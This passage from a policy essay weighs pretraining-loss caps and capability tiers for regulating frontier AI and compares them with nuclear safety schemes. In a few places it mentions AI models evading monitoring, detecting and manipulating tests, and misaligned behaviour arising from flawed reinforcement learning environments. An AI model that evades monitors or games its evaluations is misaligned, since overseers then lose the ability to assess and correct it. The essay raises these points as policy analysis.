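The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

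Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Loss per token, for example, depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65, so only the second falls below a limit of 0.69. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference, but it would not stop a company from moving useful material out of pretraining and into a later stage.

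The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Experience with earlier models strongly supports the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time did not come from pretraining. But a cap could still slow companies down. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that, at a fixed perplexity, the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models rose about half as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies'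 models behaved the same way, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would behave the same way, especially once companies had a reason to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These measures are closer to the harm, but developers or models can distort them too. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

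In the nuclear scheme, the closest thing to a perplexity limit is the dose above which a fault goes into design basis analysis. A perplexity limit could likewise determine which AI models need a full analysis, if companies measured perplexity in the same way and combined it with other triggers. It cannot determine what protection those models need, because two models with the same perplexity may have very different uses and safeguards.

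### Arguments for and against tiers

Tiers save effort by not requiring a company to prove every feature of a chatbot to the standard of its biological weapons safeguards. A company that had to do so would either give up or do all the work badly. Tiers also let outsiders check a company against requirements it wrote down before it had a finished model and a launch date. Without tiers, as Anthropic acknowledges, companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

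However, an inaccurate test can put a model in the wrong tier. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that rules based on capability depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to support such rules. A company that wrongly placed a model below a threshold could follow its framework faithfully and still release the model without the safeguards it needed. Nuclear operators can also choose the wrong category, so ONR wants them to err towards the higher one near a boundary.

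Capability tiers can also draw attention away from safeguards. OpenAI has called for public oversight and accountability "proportional to capabilities", according to Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025). But Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether someone can misuse a model for a weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. So two equally capable models could pose very different risks. The nuclear scheme avoids this problem by ranking the safeguards separately.

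The most serious objection is that developers can choose tiers to suit themselves. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* lists changes to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Some revision is healthy in a field that moves this fast. But a company about to reach a threshold has an obvious reason to find fault with it, and readers cannot easily tell whether a change corrects a flaw or just suits the company.

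Competition also puts pressure on safety commitments. Anthropic's earlier policy promised safeguards regardless of what its rivals did. The current one separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a careful company that paused might fall behind careless ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that being honest about such limits is better than making commitments a company will not keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

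Developers do not always interpret their safety thresholds in the way that is most convenient for them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the speed of AI progress, whether the company has observed it or only expects it. If capability normally grew by the equivalent of nine times as much computing a year, a doubled rate would mean 81 times. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic could have used the lack of firmer evidence as a reason to wait.

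British nuclear operators and Anthropic both design their own schemes. The main difference is that the operators' schemes have to satisfy an independent inspector with legal powers, while Anthropic's policy is voluntary. Under that policy, Anthropic promises external review by at least one disinterested party for models that reach the research threshold. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.
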